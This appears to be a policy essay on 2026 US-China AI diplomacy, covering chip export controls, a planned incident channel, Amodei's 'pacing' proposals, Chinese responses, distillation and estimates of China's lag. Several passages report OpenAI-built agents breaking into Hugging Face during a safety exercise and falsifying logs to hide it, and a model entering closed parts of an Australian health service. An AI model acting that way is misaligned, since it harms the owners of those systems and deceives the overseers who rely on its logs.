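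Trump and Xi expected to meet again at the G20 summit of large economies in Miami on December 14 and 15. As early as July, American planners were treating the event largely as a setting for the two leaders to meet, according to *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* (Patrick, 2026). About two weeks before the summit, Trump told Fox News that Xi would attend, according to Argumenty i Fakty's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). On December 4 he said only that China would be represented in some way, the Greek site myportal.gr reported. The main unfinished business from Shenzhen was tariff cuts and a trade truce that runs until January 10.

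### Whether the summits delayed American chip controls

The best evidence that China gained cover comes from the Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026). Several sources told the newspaper that Bessent had spent months pushing for action against China's access to the most powerful American chips. Trump's courtship of Xi and advisers skeptical of commercial warfare with Beijing slowed the process. Meanwhile, Chinese companies had months to get those chips indirectly.

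The United States bans sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies could still use these chips to train their best models by renting computing power from data centers that had bought them legally in countries such as Malaysia and Thailand. The heads of leading Chinese laboratories have said that a shortage of computing power holds them back, so any delay in closing this loophole helped China meet its greatest need.

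Washington closed off much of China's indirect access to advanced chips on November 16, hours before Trump and Bessent left for Asia. The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) gives the main terms. Overseas data centers that serve companies in China, Russia, Iran or Cuba must identify the end users. Sellers also need additional licenses to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the rule treats diversion as more likely. Data centers that already supply a large amount of computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days to obtain licenses, according to Head Topics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to China as Trump Meets Xi*, its newsroom's AI-assisted digest of press reports. Systems used by online retailers and social media companies are exempt.

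There was a delay, then a substantial new restriction three days before the summit. How much of the delay was due to talking?

The Korea Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department announced in early 2025 that it would replace a Biden-era licensing rule, which it had stopped enforcing. It did not replace the rule until November 16, 2026, and in that time billions of dollars' worth of restricted chips reached data centers that Chinese AI companies used. Trump and Xi agreed to an AI dialogue only in May 2026, so the talks can't explain the first year or more of inaction.

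The department also had its own reasons for moving slowly, as Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick favored looser controls than Bessent did. Republic World's *US Tightens AI Chip Export Rules Ahead Of Trump-Xi Meeting*, citing CNN, says the department resisted the new rule for some time while Bessent, Greer and Secretary of State Marco Rubio pushed for it. The Treasury and the National Security Council eventually wrote the rule.

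Good relations with Xi clearly mattered in the last few months of the delay. On the day of the rule, Trump told reporters, "One view is you don't want to insult China," and he would not say that this view was wrong. But he was protecting the whole relationship, including trade, and none of these reports attributes the delay to the AI dialogue in particular. Even if he and Xi had never mentioned AI, Trump would have had much the same reason to avoid a quarrel about chips before a summit.

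Bessent and Greer, who negotiated with China about AI, had both met He Lifeng in New York, and both wanted the tougher rule. Opponents of talks might have expected negotiating to make them more cautious. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under Biden and took part in the Geneva talks, thought Bessent was showing Beijing that he would not give up chip controls for the sake of cooperation on AI risks. American officials say the controls are not negotiable.

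A scandal may have mattered more than any of this. Days before the rule appeared, Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, after scrutiny of his ties to a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese firms. American authorities were investigating whether Megaspeed had diverted chips to China. The company says it complies with the law. The Commerce Department came under intense pressure for failing to act, and Bessent won an argument he had been losing for months. Without the scandal, the delay might have lasted through Shenzhen and possibly through Miami.

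### What restraint the talks produced

China gained a few months from the 2026 summits without having to stop anything, whereas Iran had to stop enriching uranium to keep its case out of the UN Security Council for more than two years. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official who argues for narrow talks under pressure, called the November rule "the first good-faith effort" in a year and a half to close the loopholes.

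The summits also restrained Beijing. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures after the new rule, but some American officials expected China to hold off until after Trump's visit so as not to spoil it. A Bloomberg article in The Straits Times, *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, reported that China needed to preserve its relationship with Trump to stop a spiral of new controls. One economist it quoted advised Beijing not to reimpose its own controls on rare earths, a group of metals that American manufacturers need. A meeting that both governments value gives each a reason to put off unwelcome measures, though in AI chips the United States has more of them ready.

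The 90 days allowed for licenses end in mid-February 2027. The Commerce Department, which resisted the rule, has the power to enforce it. If Washington enforces the rule loosely while bargaining over tariffs, China will have gained cover.

There is less sign of a one-sided slowdown in AI development itself. In September Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to keep the American lead. After Shenzhen, Bessent said the best defense against dangerous Chinese models was for American laboratories to stay ahead. The reporting on these talks describes no American company delaying a model because of them and no government project waiting for a summit. In the simple model of the value of talking, the probability of a one-sided slowdown was low for training and noticeably higher for chip controls, at least until November.

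The talks did not visibly slow China either. The announced agreements did not require China to change a law, inspect a laboratory or stop a training run, and the reports do not attribute any change in China's domestic AI regulation to the talks. The same is true of the United States. Both governments promised to talk more and to send warnings, but neither accepted any limits on building AI.

### What the incident channel could do

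The incident channel is the most practical product of these talks, but it was not working just before the Shenzhen summit. People familiar with the discussions said in mid-November that it had "yet to become operational" and that senior officials still relied mostly on direct contact with each other, according to Head Topics. Neither government had publicly said who would run the channel, what each side would report or what the recipient of a warning should do.

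Deciding what to report will be difficult. Paul Triolo, who specializes in Chinese technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that one likely reason for a warning would be an AI agent (a system that takes actions by itself, such as running software) getting into websites or other online systems in either country without permission. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, expected the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital.

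In July 2026, nearly 700 agents built with models from the American company OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise and tried to hide the break-in by falsifying logs. Triolo's test would probably require a warning in this case, but Chan's might not unless the break-in had caused damage comparable to closing a hospital. OpenAI also said that one of its models had entered parts of an Australian health statistics service that were closed to the public. Neither test would clearly cover that incident, because the service was in a third country.

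A government also has to know about an incident before it can warn anyone. Triolo said both countries would first need to require their major AI companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on when to pass a report to each other. He thought they would need technical staff for this, perhaps at existing AI safety institutes. This would be a real but fairly modest domestic change for both countries.

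Quick contact between the two governments matters most if an accident looks like an attack. Christopher LaRoche, writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, warned that Washington and Beijing lack a common understanding of how to respond, so one could mistake a technical failure for aggression. Melanie Sisson of Brookings distinguishes accidents and unexpected behavior during research from deliberate attacks that use AI. She said the two leaders should be in contact quickly if an incident affected nuclear command systems.

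But a warning that an attack was an accident is hard to believe on its own, because a government whose agents had broken into a Chinese power company on purpose would say the same thing. A government that had really lost control of its agents might have to hand over their logs or help shut them down to be believed, and either step could expose its methods. Triolo thought the channel's durability would depend on how well it protected sensitive information. Chan suggested starting with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, though he warned that distrust could hinder even those.

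Several of these specialists had low expectations for the talks. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology said the realistic aim was to begin discussing how each country sees the risks and what it can do about them within its own system. Sisson expected no breakthrough in November but thought a modest agreement could support later ones. McGuire thought September's limited results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow, because China is close enough to the United States to believe it can catch up. He still thought talks had some value in helping each government understand the risks.

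The channel could help to prepare a conditional pause even if neither government intends it to. The channel needs a definition of a "serious" incident, companies that report promptly, and officials in both capitals who can judge a report. A pause that started after a serious incident would need the same things. By mid-November the two governments had publicly announced none of them.

### What each side learned

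The Americans learned from the Geneva talks that Chinese officials cared more about chips than about runaway AI. This was disappointing but useful, and they would not have learned it as clearly from a speech by Xi. The Chinese learned that the US government wanted to discuss limits on AI while continuing to restrict China's access to chips, which probably confirmed their fear of a trap.

The talks did little to settle what China is trying to build. Chinese officials say they want specialized systems spread across industry and do not seek a general superintelligence. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace described the American suspicion that this might be a "fake out" for a secret program "hidden in the mountains somewhere". Most of the insiders the Los Angeles Times consulted thought Beijing's guidance to its companies reflected its real intentions. Remler disagreed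 in part, saying that China was behind because it lacked chips and that its engineers had been impressed by Mythos "to the point of despair".

Remler cites what Chinese engineers say in public, not what their government said in Geneva. Beijing could likewise learn about the split between Bessent and Lutnick from American newspapers. Private talks would be more useful if each side learned something it could not read elsewhere, such as whether the other would accept inspectors and on what terms. Nothing in the public accounts suggests that anyone has asked about inspectors.

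These events also bear on the argument for preparing a framework before a "warning shot". Mythos was at least a mild warning shot, since it frightened both governments and brought them back to talks within weeks. In 2026 they returned to the idea of a red telephone for AI, which Xi had seemed to favor in Woodside two and a half years earlier. But the first round of talks had left them no draft rules for the channel, whereas the test-ban negotiators of 1963 had an earlier proposal to return to. Six months after the Beijing summit, the channel still did not work.

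## The American calls to slow down in 2026 and what China would gain

From July to November 2026, people who build AI in the United States publicly asked for slower development. Their campaign is an imperfect test of what talks with China would do, because no government joined it and nobody made Beijing a formal offer. But the best-known appeal did reach the American and Chinese governments, and both dismissed it within days.

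The campaigners' word for what they wanted was "pacing", which means deliberately slowing the development of the most advanced AI without stopping it.

### From a staff letter to a delayed model

On July 28, more than 1,200 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The sentence quoted in MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026) asks for "an international effort" to develop these tools. The signers were asking to prepare for a possible slowdown, not to start one yet, much as supporters of talks want a framework ready before a "warning shot".

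A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that its agents were behind the Hugging Face break-in. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". In the dilemma the headline describes, every company might prefer a general slowdown to a race, but each would lose ground by slowing alone. OpenAI backed the letter, though its statement, which Mowshowitz quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, put the need for pacing "at some point in the future".

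On September 12 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026) that this point had already arrived. AI systems had begun to speed up the building of their successors, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face could have caused a catastrophe if they had been more capable. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk, if companies used it for safety work.

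He proposed three steps:

- AI companies would give outside evaluators permanent access to their offices and systems, much as some bank supervisors have. Anthropic committed to this at once.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law made this difficult.
- The United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, while taking the problem of verification seriously.

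According to the Associated Press' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026), the last step is meant to keep Chinese companies from speeding up while American ones hold back. Amodei wrote that global pacing "will require cooperation with China" and cited the Cold War's Strategic Arms Limitation Talks. But he also wrote that a Chinese lead in AI would be a "grave danger" to the United States and the world, as quoted in KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

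He wanted Washington to keep advanced chips and chip-making equipment from China, stop chip smuggling, and prevent companies in authoritarian countries from distilling American models without permission. He wrote that democracies should keep a lead "as large as possible", according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*. Willison (2026) notes that Anthropic had already called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation shortly before the staff letter appeared in July.

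Altman agreed with Amodei the same day and promised that OpenAI would admit independent evaluators too. Elon Musk, who owns a rival AI company, wrote that Amodei was "right", according to Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’*. Neither commented specifically on the demands about China.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30, Amodei (2026) restated the China step, writing that the United States should pursue coordination on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". He welcomed the incident channel the two governments had agreed on in September. He also called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because, he argued, authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He was therefore never proposing a mutual pause, although critics often responded as if he were proposing a unilateral one.

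The sequel also announced that Anthropic had postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. (Pretraining is the initial stage, in which a model learns from a very large body of data.) According to the passage, which StanislavKrym (2026) reproduces in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, the delay was meant to improve alignment and the security of the model's weights, the numbers that a thief would need to copy it. No incident had forced the decision. OpenAI also said it favored pacing, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

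Outsiders have no way to confirm the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the new training run begin. The best evidence is the prospectus that Anthropic filed on October 26, before selling shares to the public. In it, Anthropic disclosed a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there would have carried legal risk. Anthropic also kept releasing finished models on schedule during the autumn. As a costly signal, the delay is somewhat credible to an American investor but much less so to a Chinese official, who has little reason to trust an American prospectus.

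Amodei does not connect the delay to diplomacy in his explanation. The delay is a small, one-sided slowdown by one company, and it would probably have happened even if the two governments had never discussed AI.

### How Beijing answered

China's official reply came on September 14 from Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun. He said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, and that all parties should work together. Guo was objecting to Amodei's tone and his treatment of China, and did not say whether AI should develop more slowly.

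The state-run Global Times had been blunter the day before. Its editorial called the essay "packed with containment provisions targeting China" and a "Cold War playbook" for AI. According to excerpts in NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"*, the editorial also argued that shutting China out of AI innovation would increase "risks of loss of control" worldwide. It accepted the danger Amodei described and used it as a reason to include China.

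China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an article about AI on the same Sunday in the state magazine China Cyberspace. TVN24's Polish report, *Chiny wbrew trendowi. "Sianie strachu"*, describes it in some detail. Chen accused hostile forces of using AI for propaganda and for a struggle over how Chinese people think, which he considered a direct threat to the political system. He named Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as models that people were using as weapons. His article appeared a day after Amodei's essay, so it was probably not written as an answer, but it is still useful evidence of what worries a senior security official. In this account, Chen feared American AI in the hands of China's enemies, whereas Amodei mainly feared AI that nobody controlled.

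On September 16 the Global Times cited three experts in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi 2026). Ma Jihua, a telecom industry specialist, said that a country in the lead naturally wants everyone else to slow down when staying ahead gets harder. He added, "No company will actually slow down." Li Yong, a trade researcher, called the appeal to slow down a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments had not given them an overwhelming advantage. Zhou Mi, also a trade researcher, blamed zero-sum thinking in Washington but said that major economies needed to coordinate on AI.

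Zhou's answer was the most open of the three, though it set out no terms. The newspaper had asked two trade specialists and one telecoms specialist about an AI safety proposal, and they answered with points about commercial advantage. Chinese researchers who work on controlling AI might have answered differently.

*How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) describes a blog post by Liu Shengyu, an engineer at DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI companies. Liu writes the low-level code that makes AI chips run efficiently, and he expected AI to match him at this within a year. He wrote that slacking off or sabotaging his company's training would change nothing because other companies would develop their models anyway, so he felt he had "no choice but to join the cruel arms race". He especially did not want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI, and he thought everyone should have cheap,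 open access to it.

Liu regretted the race more openly than any of the officials, but he still distrusted the American who had proposed slowing it. A promise by other companies to stop would address his reason for continuing, but not his fear about who would be ahead when they stopped. He is one engineer and does not speak for DeepSeek or the Chinese government.

Kendra Schaefer, who researches Chinese technology policy at the consultancy Trivium, thinks the official response looked more dismissive than it was. In the Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, she says that Beijing takes AI risk seriously and plans a good deal of regulation, but will not accept that its own progress is the problem. This fits Xi Jinping's remark in July, which he repeated in Shenzhen, that AI should always remain under human control. According to the podcast,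 an accident may not bring the two countries together. A major security incident might make Beijing restrict the models that Chinese companies now give away, but its conduct during the Covid-19 pandemic suggests that it would not share what had happened.

### Why chip controls made the proposal look like containment

If both countries had accepted Amodei's plan and slowed their laboratories equally for a year, the United States would have kept its lead. Meanwhile, tighter controls on chips, smuggling and distillation would have made it harder for China to catch up afterward. A Chinese reader could believe Amodei was sincere about the danger and still conclude that the plan would leave China worse off.

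Reagan rejected Brezhnev's proposed freeze in 1982 for a similar reason, even though Brezhnev had not also asked to restrict NATO's supplies. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) assumes that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place.

The essay's timing made it easy to be suspicious. A few days earlier, the FBI and two other American agencies had accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" distillation. China's Commerce Ministry called the charge groundless and said that many AI companies use distillation and that Washington wanted a monopoly. Amodei then told CBS News that he had "a hawkish position on China", a phrase that Shultz (2026) repeated in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*.

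Amodei had a serious reason for joining the two demands. If China will not agree to slow down, the United States can slow down only by giving up some of its lead, and chip controls protect that lead. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) notes that Amodei acknowledged this limit. The chip controls made the plan tolerable to Americans who fear China, but they were also the part that Beijing found most offensive.

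In *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, written to The Straits Times, the freelance policy adviser Lorenzo Falcucci accepted that the arguments for export controls might be sound. But he thought it unrealistic to expect China to negotiate after Amodei had called it a grave danger, and suggested stressing what both countries stood to lose instead. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agreed that the United States could not simply stop while China continued. But he said Amodei had asserted the danger of a Chinese lead without showing which abilities mattered, how large a lead would be dangerous, or how China would react to an overwhelming American lead.

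A gentler essay would probably have gained less than Falcucci hoped. Ma's objection, that the leader wants others to slow down, does not mention chips and would apply to almost any slowdown an American proposed in 2026. Jake Sullivan described the same suspicion of a "trap" after the Geneva talks. If the essay had left out the chip controls, the Global Times would have lost its best evidence but could still have explained the proposal the same way.

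The quarrel did little visible damage to diplomacy, however. Less than two weeks after Guo's remarks, the two governments agreed to a regular dialogue on AI. Evidently, a quarrel over public proposals need not stop private talks, at least when the proposals come from a company executive.

### Why Washington refused

President Donald Trump rejected the appeal as quickly as Beijing did. On September 13 he said the United States was leading China and he wanted to keep it that way, because "whoever wins AI wins". The next day he called efforts to slow AI a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China move ahead. On Tuesday, House Speaker Mike Johnson said the United States could not have a moratorium without losing its competitive edge to China, and that AI companies could regulate themselves. Elliot Leavy took Trump's side in the British magazine UnHerd, under the headline *Anthropic’s AI slowdown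 plan is a gift to China* (Leavy 2026).

Johnson replied about a moratorium, which Amodei had not proposed. Amodei had written that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Scott Alexander's dialogue from March makes fun of treating a slowdown as a moratorium in this way. But Johnson's worry also applies to a partial slowdown, and Amodei shared it. He told CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" in his plan was what to do if China and other adversaries chose not to slow.

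Trump and Amodei both said their aim was to stay ahead of China, but Trump's policy was in one respect easier on China. Amodei would have slowed American laboratories and cut off China's supplies. Trump wanted the laboratories to run at full speed, but he had been open to selling China Nvidia's H200, an advanced AI chip, and by mid-September his administration had not imposed sanctions for distillation.

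Both Trump and Johnson assumed that China would gain from an American slowdown. How much it would gain depends on how much Chinese laboratories rely on American ones.

### How far behind China is, and how much it copies

A December 2026 analysis in the newsletter ChinaTalk estimates that China is about 6 to 7 months behind the United States and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow closely behind American companies.

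Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers, is the best-known way to follow a leading developer. It can spare a company much of the trial and error behind the stronger model's skill. It works especially well for software, because the company can run the copied code and keep only the examples that pass their tests. In September, the Chinese company Alibaba allegedly ran a distillation campaign of 151 million exchanges that targeted software engineering and long tasks.

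American companies now hide most of their models' step-by-step reasoning, which is valuable training material. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its measures cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent. But it expects attackers to find ways around them, and a gray market in China already resells access to Claude through foreign intermediaries. Distillers can also still see the actions a model takes while writing software.

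ChinaTalk prefers the word "drafting", a cycling term for saving effort by riding close behind someone who blocks the wind. Chinese laboratories can adopt methods that American ones have already shown to work. They can buy training data months after the leaders did, perhaps for a tenth of the price. They can also read American researchers' blog posts, and spies can steal secrets or a model's weights.

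Epoch, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average. For the value of copying, ChinaTalk relies on work by IFP, an American policy institute. IFP estimates that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, which should give the Americans a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation cuts that lead by about 6.5 months. The remaining gap of about 6.5 months is close to the one Epoch observed, which gives some support to both figures.

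That support weakens when ChinaTalk corrects Epoch's figure. Epoch dates models by public release, but American companies often keep their best models to themselves for months, while there is evidence that Chinese companies rush theirs out. ChinaTalk therefore adds two months, which makes the true gap about nine. If the American lead in computing power is worth only 13 months, copying would then recover 4 months, not 6.5. ChinaTalk suspects that copying is actually worth more than 6.5 months, because distillation is only one of the ways to copy. Then the gap without copying would be more than 15 months, and the Americans must have some advantage besides computing power. The evidence is not enough to determine how much copying is worth. IFP had little to calibrate its estimate with, mainly experiments that DeepSeek published about distilling its own model R1.

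Other people's figures differ, partly because they measure different things.

| Source | Estimate of the American lead |
|---|---|
| Epoch, by public release | about 7 months |
| ChinaTalk, allowing for unreleased models | about 9 months |
| Amodei, November 2026 | rarely more than 6 to 12 months |
| IFP, from computing power and without distillation | about 13 months |
| Stanford AI Index, quoted by Qi | 2.7 percent in overall performance |

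The Stanford figure, which the Global Times used to show that China had nearly caught up, is a difference in test scores. It can't be converted into a lead in months, because two models can score within a few points of each other on an easy test and far apart on a hard one. The comparison of computing power is also uncertain. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, an earlier article on Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, put the American advantage at 10 to 1 for the two countries as a whole, which would be worth about 11 months on IFP's reasoning.

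Anthropic has argued that Chinese laboratories stay close by exploiting gaps in export controls and by distilling American models. That may well be true, but Anthropic loses business to cheap Chinese competitors, so it benefits from a high estimate of copying. ChinaTalk considered and rejected the alternative explanation that Chinese engineers use their chips more efficiently. Laboratories with more computing power can run more experiments, so they should find more of these efficiency gains, and the Chinese discoveries spread to American companies too.

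### What a six-month release delay would do

ChinaTalk separates two policies that people often call pacing. In one, companies limit what goes into AI development, such as computing power or the use of AI to automate research. In the other, they wait longer before releasing each model so that they can test it. A release delay is not pacing, because the companies still improve their models as fast as before.

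Its example is a six-month release delay when copying American models saves China six months. Chinese laboratories would lose about six months of new models to learn from, so the balance between the two countries might hardly change. If China would be 13 months behind without copying, copying wins back six, and American companies have so far released each model as soon as they finished it, then China starts out seven months behind. The table shows its position once the delay has had its full effect.

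| Case | Months behind the best model in American laboratories | Months behind the best American model on sale |
|---|---|---|
| No delay | 7 | 7 |
| 6-month delay ends all gains from copying | 13 | 7 |
| 6-month delay ends half of them | 10 | 4 |
| 6-month delay ends none of them | 7 | 1 |
| 6-month delay ends all of them, but American training also loses 6 months | 7 | 1 |
| 12-month delay ends all gains from copying | 13 | 1 |

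The second row is ChinaTalk's example. Customers would see no change in the American lead, because the American models on sale would be six months older and the Chinese ones would in effect be six months older too. Inside the laboratories, the American lead would nearly double.

This result depends on how Chinese companies copy American models. If they learn mostly by querying the models on sale, a release delay hurts them. If they rely mostly on spies, leaks and conversations between researchers, the delay does little to hurt them, and within a few months they sell models almost as good as the American ones. The better security that Anthropic wanted before its next training run would therefore also make a release delay safer.

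The delay would widen the American lead only if it also didn't slow American training. Companies pay for chips partly with income from new models, and ChinaTalk expects a delay to reduce that income, though it does not expect all the lost business to go to Chinese companies. If the lost income set American laboratories back six months, the gain in the lead would disappear.

Beyond a short delay, each further month would shorten the lead that customers see by a month, because China can lose only what it gains from copying, which is six months in this example. Even a short delay would shorten that lead if American companies had already stopped most copying by other means. China would then start 13 months behind on both measures, and a six-month delay would cut the market lead to seven months without adding to the laboratory lead.

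Which column matters depends on the danger. A general who fears Chinese cyberweapons will look at the laboratories, and so might someone who fears losing control of AI. But a release delay does little about the second fear, because companies would still build the most dangerous models, and use them internally, as quickly as before. A release delay weakens the United States least against China, but it also does the least to slow AI.

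### What slowing the work itself would do

Limiting computing power would slow development, and ChinaTalk expects it to use up a sizable part of the American lead, but not all of it, because each step up in ability needs several times as much computing power as the last. A 16-to-1 advantage is four doublings, so if it is worth 13 months, each doubling is worth a little over three months.

| Share of computing power American laboratories give up | Lead without copying | Lead if copying recovers half of it | Lead if copying always recovers 6.5 months |
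|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 months | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Half | 9.75 months | 4.9 | 3.3 |
| Three quarters | 6.5 months | 3.3 | 0 |

So American laboratories could give up half their computing power and probably stay a few months ahead, but a cut of three quarters might leave them level with Chinese ones. These figures are rough, and they assume that Chinese laboratories add no more chips than American ones do. If the Americans accepted a fixed cap while China kept building data centers, the lead would shrink every year. Export controls would prevent this, which is another reason Americans who want the United States to slow down alone tend to want strict controls. The November rule on overseas data centers is directly relevant, because IFP's 16-to-1 ratio includes computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad.

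Anthropic's own six-week delay is small on this scale, at 12 to 23 percent of the 6 to 12 months that Amodei gives as the usual upper range of the American lead. China would have gained the full six weeks only if every leading American company had waited and Chinese laboratories had lost nothing by having less to copy. Anthropic waited alone, and Amodei wrote that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so much of the benefit probably went to OpenAI and Google.

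If the United States slowed down, Chinese companies would probably keep building, as Johnson expects, but they would lose part of the advantage of following, which has helped keep them close. If they took the lead, they would need more effort to keep the same pace. The claim that China would simply race past is therefore too strong. In the simple model of the value of talking, losing part of the advantage of following lowers L, the loss from a one-sided slowdown, as long as the slowdown is short.

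ChinaTalk takes this as a reason to think the United States could regulate its companies without an agreement with China. *America First*, another newsletter article, also asks whether the United States could do this, on the ground that only one country can produce a frontier model. If they are right, talks with China are both less dangerous and less necessary.

They disagree with Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, about how long the slowdown has to last. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, and that the American lead is nowhere near that long. He thinks even 15 months would not be enough. Amodei thinks a year or two of extra time would greatly reduce the risk, and much of that time might come from the American lead, given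 good security and strict chip controls. On Lifland's view, a long enough slowdown would need China's consent, so the United States would have to talk to a government that has so far read American proposals to slow down as attempts to hold it back.

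## The claim that a rival would steer the talks from inside

Some opponents of talks think China would have help from people on the American side. They argue that the American political system lets a foreign government publish in American media, finance sympathetic groups and get to know people who advise Congress, while Americans who tried the same in Beijing would have little success. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, said in a statement on data centers that the Chinese Communist Party "exploits our openness".

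People who make this claim also think China has a motive to encourage Americans who want a pause and to place a few of its own people among them, because a country that is behind gains if the leader stops. In the Astral Codex Ten thread, the commenter who wanted to block negotiations argued that without a pause China loses either way, because America will either reach advanced AI first or destroy the world trying. Such influence would matter more during talks, since people who now write articles and run campaigns might help draft the American position.

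The part about openness is hard to dispute. The motive is less certain, because a pause helps the country that is behind only if it can catch up in the meantime, and strict chip controls during the pause would make that difficult. In 1982 Reagan thought the Soviet Union favored a nuclear freeze because it was ahead. People can suspect a rival of promoting a pause whichever side is leading, so the suspicion needs evidence of what the rival has done.

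### Spies, agents and sincere advocates

The claim mixes up three problems. One is spying on the delegation. Chinese intelligence might read the American negotiators' messages or recruit an interpreter, and learn the least that Washington would accept. This could happen in talks about tariffs too, and the risk doesn't depend on whether the negotiators favor a pause.

An agent of influence, who may never steal a document, argues in meetings for dropping an inspection or accepting a weaker definition and hides who is behind the advice.

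Some people want a pause because they believe AI is dangerous. Their view may suit Beijing, but nobody there directs them, and they would hold it even if China objected. A security service can look for spies and secret payments, but it would find neither among them, so the only way to answer these people is to show that they are wrong.

The terms a person supports are a better clue to whether they work for a rival than their support for a pause. An agent working for China would have little reason to insist that China accept inspectors, or to defend American chip controls. Pause AI asks for a treaty that binds China, and Amodei wants to slow development and tighten the controls. An agent might take such positions to win trust, but would then spend much of their time arguing against China's interests.

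### The Soviet campaign in the peace movement

The best-documented precedent is from the early 1980s, when Americans were campaigning for a freeze on both superpowers' nuclear weapons and Europeans were protesting against the missiles NATO had decided in 1979 to deploy. The Soviet Union tried to influence both movements through what it called "active measures", which included propaganda, front organizations and secret agents.

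In July 1982 the House intelligence committee held closed hearings on these operations, and it released most of the testimony that November. *Soviet "Active Measures" and the Freeze* (1982), a White House file at the Reagan Library, quotes Edward O'Malley, the FBI's head of intelligence. He testified that the KGB, the Soviet security service, had secretly passed money to the Communist Party USA. Party members held the main posts in the US Peace Council, the American branch of a Soviet front organization. The council had helped plan a disarmament rally in New York on June 12, 1982. O'Malley put the crowd at about 500,000 and said he would not attribute its size to these groups. According to Time's *The KGB*, he also said the KGB had not "significantly" manipulated the American movement.

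Public accusations went further. In *The KGB's Magical War for 'Peace'*, published in Reader's Digest, Barron accepted that most supporters of the freeze were patriotic and sensible, but claimed that people working for communist tyranny had penetrated and distorted their movement to an amazing degree. Reagan told reporters in November 1982 that foreign agents had helped to "instigate" the movement and keep it going, though he too thought the overwhelming majority of its members were sincere. His staff assured him that O'Malley's testimony directly supported his claim about foreign agents. The testimony supported the claim that Soviet-backed groups had helped to organize a rally, but not that they had created a movement.

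The FBI assessed the claim in March 1983, and Representative Bill Young of Florida put the declassified parts of its assessment in the Congressional Record (1983). The bureau did not believe the Soviets directly controlled the peace and freeze movements or had achieved "a dominant role" in them. But it did find Soviet-controlled organizations at the highest levels of the committee that ran the June rally. Two US Peace Council officials, who were also national leaders of the Communist Party, attended the executive committee's meetings and pressed for the rally to criticize only American weapons. Other members objected, and the committee compromised on an appeal that addressed every nuclear government but put its "primary focus" on the United States.

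This is the clearest success in the declassified report, but even here it is hard to know how much the Soviets contributed. The committee's own reason was that the Soviet Union already supported several of its proposals and the rally was meant to influence Washington. Americans marching in New York might well have aimed at their own government anyway. According to an earlier intelligence memorandum quoted by the FBI, the exact Soviet contribution is "impossible to determine objectively" when a movement's policies coincide with Soviet goals.

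But the bureau also warned that Moscow did not need control. It could announce arms control proposals that appealed to Western protesters and promote those proposals through its own media. Brezhnev's offers of a freeze fit this description. China could do the same with a one-sided proposal for an AI pause, and Washington could not prevent this by refusing to talk.

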